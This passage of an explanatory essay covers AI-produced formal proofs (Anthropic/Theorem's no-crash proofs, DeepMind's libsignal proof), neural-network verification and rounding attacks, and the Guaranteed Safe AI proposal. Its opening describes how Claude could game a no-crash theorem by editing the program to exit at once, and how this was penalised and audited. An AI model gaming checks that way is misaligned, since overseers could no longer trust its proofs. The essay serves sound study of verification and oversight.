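The fourth step departs from the rule that the prover must not control the statement. Claude can't edit the theorem directly, but it can edit the program the theorem is about, so it could make a no-crash theorem trivially true by making the program exit immediately. Rocq's kernel does not protect against this. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised changes to the code, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and logged and audited every change. These precautions are sensible, but they rely on incentives and human attention. The problem doesn't arise where Claude left the code unchanged, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic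 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs Anthropic is publishing are of this kind. Anthropic is also publishing the specifications it could not prove, and has invited outsiders to check the work.

Two smaller experiments covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code meets its published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python. That proof didn't show that the description matched the real language, so the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and OpenNET reports that the differences were known edge cases.

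### What a fuzz harness leaves out

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness was never meant to be a specification. The harness usually makes one fixed series of calls to the library, and the proof covers only those calls.

They illustrate this with a small invented library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. A program may read the stream in several pieces, so the library should limit each read to the data that remains, but it mistakenly uses the stream's total size as the limit. If a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The theorem that the fuzz harness never crashes is true because the harness reads only once, but any ordinary user of the library could trigger the bug.

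Lim and colleagues measured how much real harnesses leave out in 29 of the libraries with published proofs. On average, the harness called 22.1% of the functions that the library offers to other programs. The figure was 6.5% for the JSON library cJSON and 58% for zlib. Even a harness that calls every function may call them in only one order.

A different kind of harness has been proposed that treats its input as a list of operations, such as "open, read, read, close". It skips any operation that the library's documentation forbids at that point, such as reading before opening. A theorem that the harness never crashes would then cover every program that uses the library properly. The harnesses built this way call 89.3% of the functions on average, and ordinary fuzzing with them found new bugs.

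But these harnesses are so far only a challenge to others, and proving them will be much harder. A proof about one fixed series of calls can follow the program from start to finish, but a proof that covers any series needs an invariant that every operation preserves, in this case that the reading position never passes the end of the stream. AI also wrote the new harnesses, so people have to check that they permit everything the documentation permits. Lim and colleagues checked them, but left out the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS because each has more than 2,000 functions, and they considered a harness of that size too large to review properly.

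Anthropic and Theorem's theorems also concern an unusual setting. The programs run one thread at a time on RISC-V and contain all their libraries, whereas Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and load shared libraries when the program starts. x86 is harder to verify. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports that a standard function for comparing text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V setting and 316 in the x86 version that Leip's team had to verify. The team's first published theorem assumes one particular processor and allows the program to crash during start-up, before its own code begins.

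### Signal's encryption, down to machine instructions

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof of something closer to what users want. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, applied a system of that name to libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the app Signal. They proved four properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an outsider cannot learn the secret key that two people agree on at the start of a conversation.
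- **Authentication:** each person is communicating with the person they think they are.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation can become secure again, because the two sides keep replacing their keys.

Researchers had proved properties like these about protocols before, but the Wi-Fi attacks showed that such a proof can omit something that devices do. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proof is the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

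In AlphaProof Code, one AI agent writes the specification in Lean under human guidance, and people decide what it should require. Other agents then search for proofs without supervision. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification, so an agent can't succeed by proving a weaker statement. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. These depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a formal model of the 64-bit Arm processor.

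DeepMind also tested whether the specification was strict enough to expose real mistakes. Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and that in both cases the system proved the altered version insecure. These proofs are much more informative than a failure to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents had not searched well enough. They also rule out a specification so weak that any program would satisfy it. However, two known bugs are a small sample and reveal little about other kinds of mistakes.

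The proof revealed no new flaws in Signal. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the proof does not cover group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, side channels such as timing, or key generation. Omitting key generation matters because all four properties depend on keys that an attacker cannot guess. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that a faulty change to OpenSSL in the Debian version of Linux once made keys guessable.

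Signal's proof is also about a harness. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the compiled program covers one-to-one sessions and messages but not all of libsignal. Lim and colleagues' question about which calls a harness makes therefore applies here too.

### What people still have to read and believe

| | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code |
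|---|---|---|
| What the theorem guarantees | No crash on any input under 64 MB | Secrecy and authentication of messages |
| Where the specification comes from | Existing fuzz harnesses | An AI agent that people guide |
| What to read for each program | The harness and any changes to the library | The harness and the definitions of security |
| Machine model to believe | RISC-V and single-threaded Linux programs | 64-bit Arm |
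| Proof checker to believe | Rocq | Lean |
| Length of the proofs | About 180 million lines | About 6.5 million lines |

"Never crashes" is easy to understand, and almost everyone would agree that a library should meet it, but a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Signal's four properties rule out far more of what users fear, but they need long definitions of what an attacker can do and what counts as a secret, and each definition could be wrong.

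At the illustrative rate of one error per 1,000 lines, 26,000 trusted lines would contain about 26 errors. Many would probably be harmless, either because they concern instructions that Signal never uses or because they make the theorem false, so the agents would fail to prove it. Engineers can also test a processor model against a real processor. Still, the 26,000 lines are more than five times as long as seL4's abstract specification, and a single reading would probably miss some mistakes.

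Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, makes a similar criticism of work on compiled programs. This work means people no longer have to trust the compiler or a definition of the programming language's meaning, which Keles welcomes, but it adds models of the processor and of Linux that need checking themselves. Leip replies that people have to check such a model only once and can then use it for many programs. That is true of Anthropic and Theorem's 239 programs, and it justifies spending a lot of effort on the model, but a single mistake in the model could affect all 239 theorems.

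### How much cheaper are the proofs?

Kleppmann calculates that the original seL4 proof, which took 20 person-years, required half a person-day for every line of the kernel. At that rate, proving most software correct would cost more than its bugs do. Anthropic's work took a few weeks, and DeepMind's took four weeks. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes CryptoProver, which took 11.4 hours and $466.99 in AI model fees to verify a cryptographic library used in Signal.

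These figures are not directly comparable. seL4's proof establishes functional correctness, a much stronger property than not crashing. The weeks are calendar time and don't account for team size or the cost of running the models, which Lim and colleagues say still has to come down. CryptoProver started with specifications of the library's main functions and a trusted collection of mathematical facts. Its price covers only the proof, and its result excludes the faster versions of the code that use special processor instructions.

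Even so, the difference is too large for these reservations to explain. The seL4 team spent far more time on proofs than on writing specifications, so AI has reduced the largest part of the work. The work of deciding what to prove has not shrunk nearly as much, so people now spend a larger share of their effort on specifications and machine models.

### Proofs that nobody will read

Reading the 180 million lines at one line a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take a person 25 years. The unread proof that De Millo and colleagues imagined had 20,000 lines.

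The seL4 and CompCert proofs were also long, but people wrote most of them, and in doing so worked out why each part of the program was correct. If Jonathan Shapiro is right that most of the benefit of verification comes from having to understand the problem rigorously, an AI-written proof may provide less of that benefit. The programmers get the theorem and a list of bugs, but perhaps nobody understands why the repaired program works. That may matter when somebody wants to change the program, although it doesn't make the theorem less certain.

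The difficulty of verification also used to give outsiders some evidence of its quality. Keles argues that people could assume CompCert's and seL4's theorems were not trivial, because the work took years, reviewers examined it closely and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" a thousandfold, to far more than reviewers can examine. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties they have proved and everything they had to trust. Keles credits Anthropic and DeepMind with stating these limits.

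Publishing the statements lets outsiders question them without reading the proofs. Lim and colleagues needed only the harnesses and the libraries to show how much the theorems did not cover, and their paper appeared within weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

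## What can be proved about a neural network?

Programmers write the rules that compilers, kernels and encryption libraries follow, but a *learned model*, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from training. During training, a computer adjusts the network's *parameters*, which may be thousands or billions of numbers, until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples.

The implementation is easy to describe exactly. A typical network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and, in the most common design, replaces a negative sum with zero. Engineers call this last step a *ReLU* and write it as max(0, z), where z is the sum.

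Writing the specification is much harder. CompCert's developers could define formally what a C program means, but nobody can define formally which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian or which strings of text are honest answers. People train networks for such tasks because they cannot write the rules.

A proof about a network is also hard to split into smaller, manageable proofs about its parts. Leroy could prove each of CompCert's passes correct separately because each has a specified function. Nobody has specified what the 200th unit in a network's third layer should compute, so there is usually no lemma to prove about it. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties of the whole network.

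### Small changes to an input

The property researchers study most is that a tiny change to an input should not change the network's answer. Networks often lack this property. For example, someone can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but the network will classify the altered photograph as something else.

Suppose that a network gives each possible class i a score fᵢ(x) for the input x and chooses the class with the highest score. Let x* be a particular image, which the network puts in class c. The network is *locally robust* at x* within a distance ε if

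for every x such that |xⱼ − x*ⱼ| ≤ ε for all j, and every class i other than c, f_c(x) > fᵢ(x).

Here xⱼ is the j-th number in the input, such as the amount of red in one pixel. A proof of this statement is called a *robustness certificate*. Colour values usually run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so ε = 2/255 allows each value to move by up to two steps in either direction. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 3,072 colour values. With five choices for each, there are about 10²¹⁴⁷ images within that distance, which is too many to test.

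A network can have a certificate of local robustness for an image and still classify it wrongly. For example, a network that labels every image a pedestrian is locally robust everywhere. Researchers therefore also report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images for which the network's answer is both correct and certified. This measure depends on labels that people gave to a finite set of images. A new photograph from a car's camera has no such label, so a verifier can establish that the network's answer is stable but not that it is correct.

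Richer specifications are possible when the inputs have a clear meaning. The ACAS Xu networks were built to help aircraft avoid collisions. They recommend a turn based on five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. One of their ten standard properties is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that there is no conflict.

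### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest way to prove such properties is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Take a network with two inputs, two units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
y = h₂ − h₁

Let x₁ be within 0.1 of 1.0 and x₂ within 0.1 of 0.5. So x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Then

- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, and so does h₁;
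- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7, and so does h₂;
- y lies between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

These few lines prove that y exceeds 0.5 for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs. If y were the score for "pedestrian" minus the score for "no pedestrian", a proof that y stays above zero would be a robustness certificate.

But the true range of y is narrower. Both sums are always positive here, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. y therefore always exceeds 0.7, but the interval calculation cannot prove it. For y to reach 0.6, x₁ would have to be 0.9 in one unit and 1.1 in the other. Interval calculations don't account for units sharing the same inputs, and the resulting error usually grows with every layer.

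*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the two properties people want from a verifier. A verifier is *sound* if every network it reports as robust is robust, and *complete* if it reports every robust network as robust. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete.

### Straight lines and separate cases

A better method uses formulas instead of ranges for as long as it can. In the example, it would find y = 2x₂ and get the exact range. This becomes difficult when a unit's sum may be either positive or negative, because no single formula then describes the unit.

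Let the same two inputs vary by 0.5, so that x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The sum z = x₁ − x₂ now lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and h₁ is z in some cases and zero in others. We can still put a straight line above it. Over this range, max(0, z) is never more than 0.75z + 0.375. The other sum is always positive, so

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.375 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.375,

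which is at least −0.25. Intervals alone would give only −1.

The true minimum is zero, and we can prove it by treating the two cases separately. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 2x₂, which is never negative. If x₁ is smaller, then h₁ is zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5. *Branch and bound* applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier calculates bounds for the whole problem, and if they are too loose, it splits the problem in two, either by the sign of one unit's sum or by cutting an input's range in half. It keeps splitting the parts it can't yet prove until it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

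With enough time, splitting into cases gives an exact answer, but the number of cases can double with every split. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, made exact answers feasible for these networks by combining a solver for linear inequalities with splits only where needed. Even so, some properties took days to check, and the checks on others never finished.

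No known verification method is fast for every network. A set of test problems called SAT ReLU shows why by translating logic puzzles into small networks. Solving a puzzle means finding out whether some choice of "true" and "false" for up to 100 variables satisfies a list of conditions, and the network can reach a certain output only if such a choice exists. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all puzzles of this kind quickly, and nobody knows an algorithm that can do that.

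### Certificates from random samples

*Randomized smoothing* can handle networks too large to analyse, but its guarantees are not certain. It treats the network as a black box and builds a new classifier around it. To classify an image x, the new classifier adds random noise to many copies of x, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives class c for a share p of all noisy copies of x*, where p is more than half. Then the most common answer remains c for every image within a distance of

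σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

from x*, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. If p is 84%, the distance is about σ. (Distance here is the ordinary straight-line kind, over all the pixels together.) The reason is that moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. Two clouds whose centres are close overlap heavily, so the share of answers in class c can fall only gradually.

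This formula is a theorem, but nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so people estimate it from samples. If 10,000 noisy copies all give class c, p is at least 99.93% with 99.9% confidence, and the certified distance is about 3.2σ. At most one in 1,000 such certificates will be false.

Critical systems need failure rates around one in a billion. Reducing the risk of a false certificate to that level, with the same 10,000 samples, shortens the certified distance only from 3.2σ to about 2.9σ. The limits on testing that Butler and Finelli described do not apply here, because the testers generate the noise themselves and know its distribution. The drawbacks are that every answer takes thousands of runs, that noise makes the network less accurate, and that the guarantee covers the new classifier rather than the original network.

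### What verifiers could do in 2026

The best measure of progress is an annual competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools tried to prove or refute properties of several hundred networks, each on a single rented machine. The time limits for each set of problems normally total at most six hours. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%). A deliberately simple tool that looks for counterexamples and calculates straight-line bounds, without branch and bound or a graphics processor, solved 46%.

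The table gives α,β-CROWN's results for some of the problem sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Time per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, with weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
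| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Three tools solved all the ACAS Xu problems, so what took days in 2017 now takes at most two minutes. The 47 refutations are also useful, because each includes an input on which the network breaks the rule.

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem about VGG16, although some of them let only one pixel change. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which are about a hundredth of the size. VGG16 was also the largest network in the previous year's competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The problems about it date from 2022. Large language models have more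 than a thousand times as many parameters as VGG16.

Networks also have to be trained to be easy to certify, which makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained this way. One classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% against changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, or about 3%, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A wider network was slightly more accurate at 2/255, with 85.4%, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 60.3% of the images. It ran out of time on another 14.3%, even with 1,000 seconds for each, so the wider network may be more robust than the verifier could prove.

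### Transformers and language

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them further to make proofs possible. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with the winner's 123. This result calls for caution because the problems' designers had removed nearly every case with a known counterexample, so a tool that wrongly reported "proved" would seldom be caught. ACT also had ten recorded errors on other problems.

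The sentence classifiers come closer to what people want from a chatbot. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, however the user phrases it. To state this formally, the designers collected rephrasings of a sentence and used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers. They required the classifier to give the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains those lists. The proofs cover every point in the box, but a rephrasing the designers did not collect may lie outside it, and some points inside may not match any sentence. The proofs also do not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

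The largest model covered in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. Each certificate is meant to guarantee that the model's most likely next word stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. Calculating exact sensitivities for all 50,257 possible words would take too long, so the method uses an approximation and multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were false. With a factor of 2, random tests and deliberate attacks found no false certificates in 450 cases, but the share of inputs certified at one setting fell from 54% to 40%. Because the choice of safety factor rests on testing, these certificates are weaker than proofs.

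### Rounding errors

Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The common single-precision format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 (16,777,217) exactly. In this format, adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Double precision gives 1 in either order.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding to defeat an exact verifier called MIPVerify. They worked with networks that recognise handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and proceeded in three steps:

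1. They dimmed an image until the verifier only just certified it. Dimming it further by less than one part in ten million would have lost the certificate.
2. Among all the images that the certificate covered, they looked for the one where the correct class had the smallest lead over its rivals.
3. They changed that image's pixels at random by about 0.0000002 until rounding errors wiped out the lead.

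The resulting image lay within the certified distance, but the running network put it in a different class, a change the verifier had ruled out. Jia and Rinard produced such images for several standard implementations of the same network, each of which needs its own set because it rounds differently. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures for ordinary, undimmed test images.

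These attacks depend on near-ties, so requiring a slightly larger lead would block many of them. That requirement doesn't help if an attacker supplies the network. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the type of machine they run on. A sum that gives 0 on one machine and 1 on another can serve as a switch for the rest of the network. Such a network passes verification in exact arithmetic but can misclassify most inputs on the type of machine the attacker chose. All the verifiers the researchers tested were vulnerable.

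More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the proof would still be about a different network from the one deployed. Graphics processors make the problem harder because they add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change between runs and alter the result. Szász and colleagues argue that a proof about a deployed network has to cover every result the machine could produce, and that this takes much more computation. One alternative is to run networks on whole numbers, where the order of additions does not affect the result as long as nothing overflows.

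Rounding has complicated the competition's scoring. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another earned points for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the limits exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that reported a proof.

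### Who checks the verifier?

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. But most verifiers don't back a report of "proved" with anything another program could check, so the whole verifier is part of the trusted computing base. In the competition, such a report counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Researchers build problems with known answers to catch false proofs. The SAT ReLU networks are one such set, since their designer knew from the start which puzzles have solutions. Another set, SoundnessBench, contains networks with hidden counterexamples that the usual searches are unlikely to find. In 2026, the tool NeuralSAT had eight recorded errors on the 60 SoundnessBench problems, and α,β-CROWN had one, even though α,β-CROWN's developers designed the set. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs,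 so they overstate how often the tools were unsound.

Second place went to Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University created with Claude Code in two months. It had no recorded errors, which is good for a new program, but that record is based on tests, like that of any other unproved verifier.

Work on proof assistants suggests two remedies. Verifiers could output their proofs for a small, separate program to check, which Ladner and colleagues call a longer-term goal for the competition. Alternatively, engineers could prove the verifier itself correct, as Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*.

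Their program uses a simpler method that suits verification. Suppose we know a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the lead of the top class by at most L × d. If the lead is m, no change smaller than m/L can alter the answer. In the small network above, each layer stretches distances by at most √2, so L = √2 × √2 = 2. At x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5 the output is 1, so it stays positive for every input less than 0.5 away. For this network the bound happens to be exact.

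Once L is known, certifying each new input takes only a division and a comparison, so a system can check every answer as it gives it. But a common method of calculating L approaches the true value from below, so if it stops early, L is too small and the certified distance too large. Tobler and colleagues showed that existing unverified certifiers could be exploited, and wrote a certifier in Dafny with a proof that it is sound. A sound certifier does not by itself account for rounding inside the network, which is the subject of *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

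### Shorter proofs through understanding

All these methods treat the network only as arithmetic. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) examines whether knowing how the network works helps in proving things about it. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its answers.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" (Gross et al., 2024) studies small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list, a task with a clear specification. It tries to prove that a trained model gives the right answer on at least a certain share of all possible lists. The simplest proof is to run the model on every list and count the correct answers. With 64 possible numbers, this takes about 17 million runs for lists of four, which is feasible, but about 10³⁶ runs for lists of 20.

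An explanation of how the model works can make the proof much shorter. A transformer gives each part of its input a certain amount of *attention*, and a model can solve this task by giving most of its attention to the largest number and copying that number to the output. If the model works this way, a proof can check that the larger number always gets much more attention in small combinations of numbers, then draw a conclusion about all lists.

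A proof that covers fewer cases gives a looser bound. It has to use worst-case values for whatever it skips, so the accuracy it guarantees may be much lower than the model's real accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared proofs based on different amounts of understanding of the model, and found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false, because the proof has to hold for the model's actual parameters. The search for an explanation can therefore be unreliable, like the search for any other proof, without making the guarantee unsound.

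The method can therefore also test explanations. An explanation that sounds convincing but supports only a weak bound has probably missed something about the model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose and cites two later projects that use it, from 2024 and 2025.

The main obstacle to larger models is what Gross and colleagues call *compounding structureless errors*. After researchers subtract everything they understand from a model's parameters, small and apparently random numbers remain. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof has to cover the case where they don't. If 100 leftover terms can each shift a result by up to 0.01 in either direction, the proof has to allow for a total shift of 1, although random shifts of that size would typically add up to about 0.1. With more layers, the worst cases multiply until the bound is too loose to be useful,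 much as interval bounds widen from layer to layer.

The models in the study had a single layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model. Even for these models, the researchers could do little to shorten the part of the proof about copying the number to the output. They suggest that future work might replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. Such arguments might scale to larger models, but they would no longer be proofs.

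## Could a proof cover what an AI system does in the world?

Proofs about a neural network relate its inputs to its outputs. Often that isn't enough, because the harm people worry about happens outside the computer. Whether a dose of insulin is safe, for example, depends on what it does in the patient's body. To prove that a dose is safe, engineers need a mathematical description of the body as well as of the program.

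Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to base AI safety on such descriptions. Their *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee has the same conditional form as any theorem about software:

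*If the real world behaves in a way that the world model allows, the system satisfies the specification.*

If a full proof is impossible, the verifier may give an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes exact with unlimited computing time. The definition also requires the world model to cover all the system's future effects that matter to the specification. Most of the criticism concerns this requirement.

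The AI system can propose an action, and the verifier can check it before it takes effect. This doesn't require proving anything about the inside of the system, which matters because verifiers cannot yet handle networks as large as today's language models.

### An insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower the glucose in their blood. Too much insulin can kill them within hours, and too little can kill them over a few days. Suppose a learned model reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and proposes a dose. The numbers here are invented, and a real pump would need a much more detailed model.

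The world model consists of four assumptions, with glucose in millimoles per litre:

- One unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 2 in total, and has stopped working after four hours.
- Exercise and all other causes together lower it by at most 2 in any four hours.
- The sensor is wrong by at most 1.
- The pump delivers exactly the approved dose and knows how much earlier insulin has still to act.

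The specification is that glucose never falls below 4 in the four hours after a dose. Let r be the sensor reading, u the earlier insulin that has still to act, and d the proposed dose. The verifier approves the dose only if

r − 1 − 2 − 2(u + d) ≥ 4.

If the reading is 12 and one unit has not yet acted, the largest permitted dose is 1.5 units. If the learned model outputs a dose of three units, the verifier rejects it.

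The proof is short and holds however bad the learned model is. At any moment in the four hours after a dose, the pump has added no insulin since the last dose, so the inequality already includes everything that could have lowered the glucose, and the glucose is still at least 4.

A pump that never gives insulin also satisfies the specification, but it would kill its user. The specification needs a second requirement, such as a limit on how long glucose may stay high. To prove that the pump meets it, engineers would also have to know the *least* that a unit of insulin can lower glucose and the most that a meal can raise it. The two requirements may conflict, in which case somebody has to decide which risk is worse. Dalrymple and colleagues think the public should have a say in such decisions, and they see an advantage in written specifications because outsiders can read and dispute them.

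The guarantee fails if the world model is wrong. If the user injects extra insulin by hand and doesn't enter it into the pump, u is too small and the pump may approve a dangerous dose. Engineers can make the assumptions more cautious, but if they allow for a fall of 5 from exercise instead of 2, the pump in the example may not give any insulin at all. A useful world model has to include what really happens while still allowing the system to function.

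A learned controller can also make small errors in the model more dangerous. If its training rewards low average glucose, it may repeatedly choose the largest permitted dose, where a slightly wrong limit does harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this kind of doubt. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the guarantee holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The pump takes 105,120 steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee lasts the year with a probability of about 90%. For 99.9%, ε would have to be about one in 100 million. The proof about the pump does not establish how large ε is, and measuring a rate that low runs into the limits on testing that Butler and Finelli described, because a single user would need some 950 years to go through 100 million steps.

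### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None (0), or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Models of cause and effect that a computer has learned (2) or that experts have fully checked (3) | A model proved to agree with the laws of physics (4), or a specification that holds in every possible world (5) |
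| Specification (0–7) | None (0), human judges (1), or ordinary language that an AI interprets (2) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3), or formal rules that rely on neural networks to recognise some concepts (4) | AI-written rules that people have checked (5), comprehensive hand-written rules (6), or everything people want in all contexts (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | None (0), or tests of increasing sophistication (1–5) | Searches that would cover every case if they ran forever (6–7) | A known limit on what the search has missed (8), a sound limit on the probability of failure (9), or the same with a proof that people can read (10) |

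They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The pump has a proof that people can read, which is level 10, but its world model and specification are at about level 3. A high level in one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, a perfect proof based on a trained simulator covers only the simulator's behavior.

The proof that insertion sort works comes close to level 5 for the world model, because nothing outside the computer affects whether a list is in order. Nobody yet knows how to write a level 7 specification.

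### Is the problem solved or only moved?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that even with a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing tool with about a million users, would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. For example, anyone who lists the pump's dangers will mention an overdose, but may not notice that several harmless doses can add up to one. The proof cannot succeed unless the engineers count the insulin from earlier doses. But the claim that a unit lowers glucose by at most 2 comes from medicine, and the verifier can't check it. Engineers could find out whether the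 formal model is worth the extra work by trying both methods on similar products.

Other critics argue that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, and that nobody can measure the state of a body or an economy well enough to predict what it will do. Some supporters reply that we already know the fundamental laws of physics for everything in daily life. That may be true, but it doesn't help much, because doctors can't calculate how one person will respond to insulin from the equations for electrons and have to measure the response instead.

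A better reply is that a world model does not have to predict exactly what will happen. It can give only a bound, such as a temperature staying below 50 degrees, and the bound can hold even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Engineers have long relied on approximate models with safety margins. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. This dispute is also about evidence, and the answer will differ between fields. In some fields, bounds wide enough to be true will be too wide to permit any useful action.

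It is particularly hard to prove that a system will not damage something far away. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database on another continent. A proof could rule this out only if the world model included every computer the program could reach, with all its bugs, or if the program were not allowed to send requests.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is not convincing, because a system carrying out a plan needs to predict only the events the plan depends on, and it can correct its mistakes on the way. But a guarantee needs limits that hold for everything the system might do.

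The difficulty of a safety proof depends on the specification, as the argument about DNA shows. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, had proposed safety proofs for machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each piece of DNA is safe for humans, and said it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro has since explained that they meant a much simpler proof, that the machine can make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. That proof covers only software and hardware, and the biologists remain responsible for the list. But Hatfield-Dodds's objection does apply to an example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in which an AI agent verifies that the risk from any given sequence is below a set limit.

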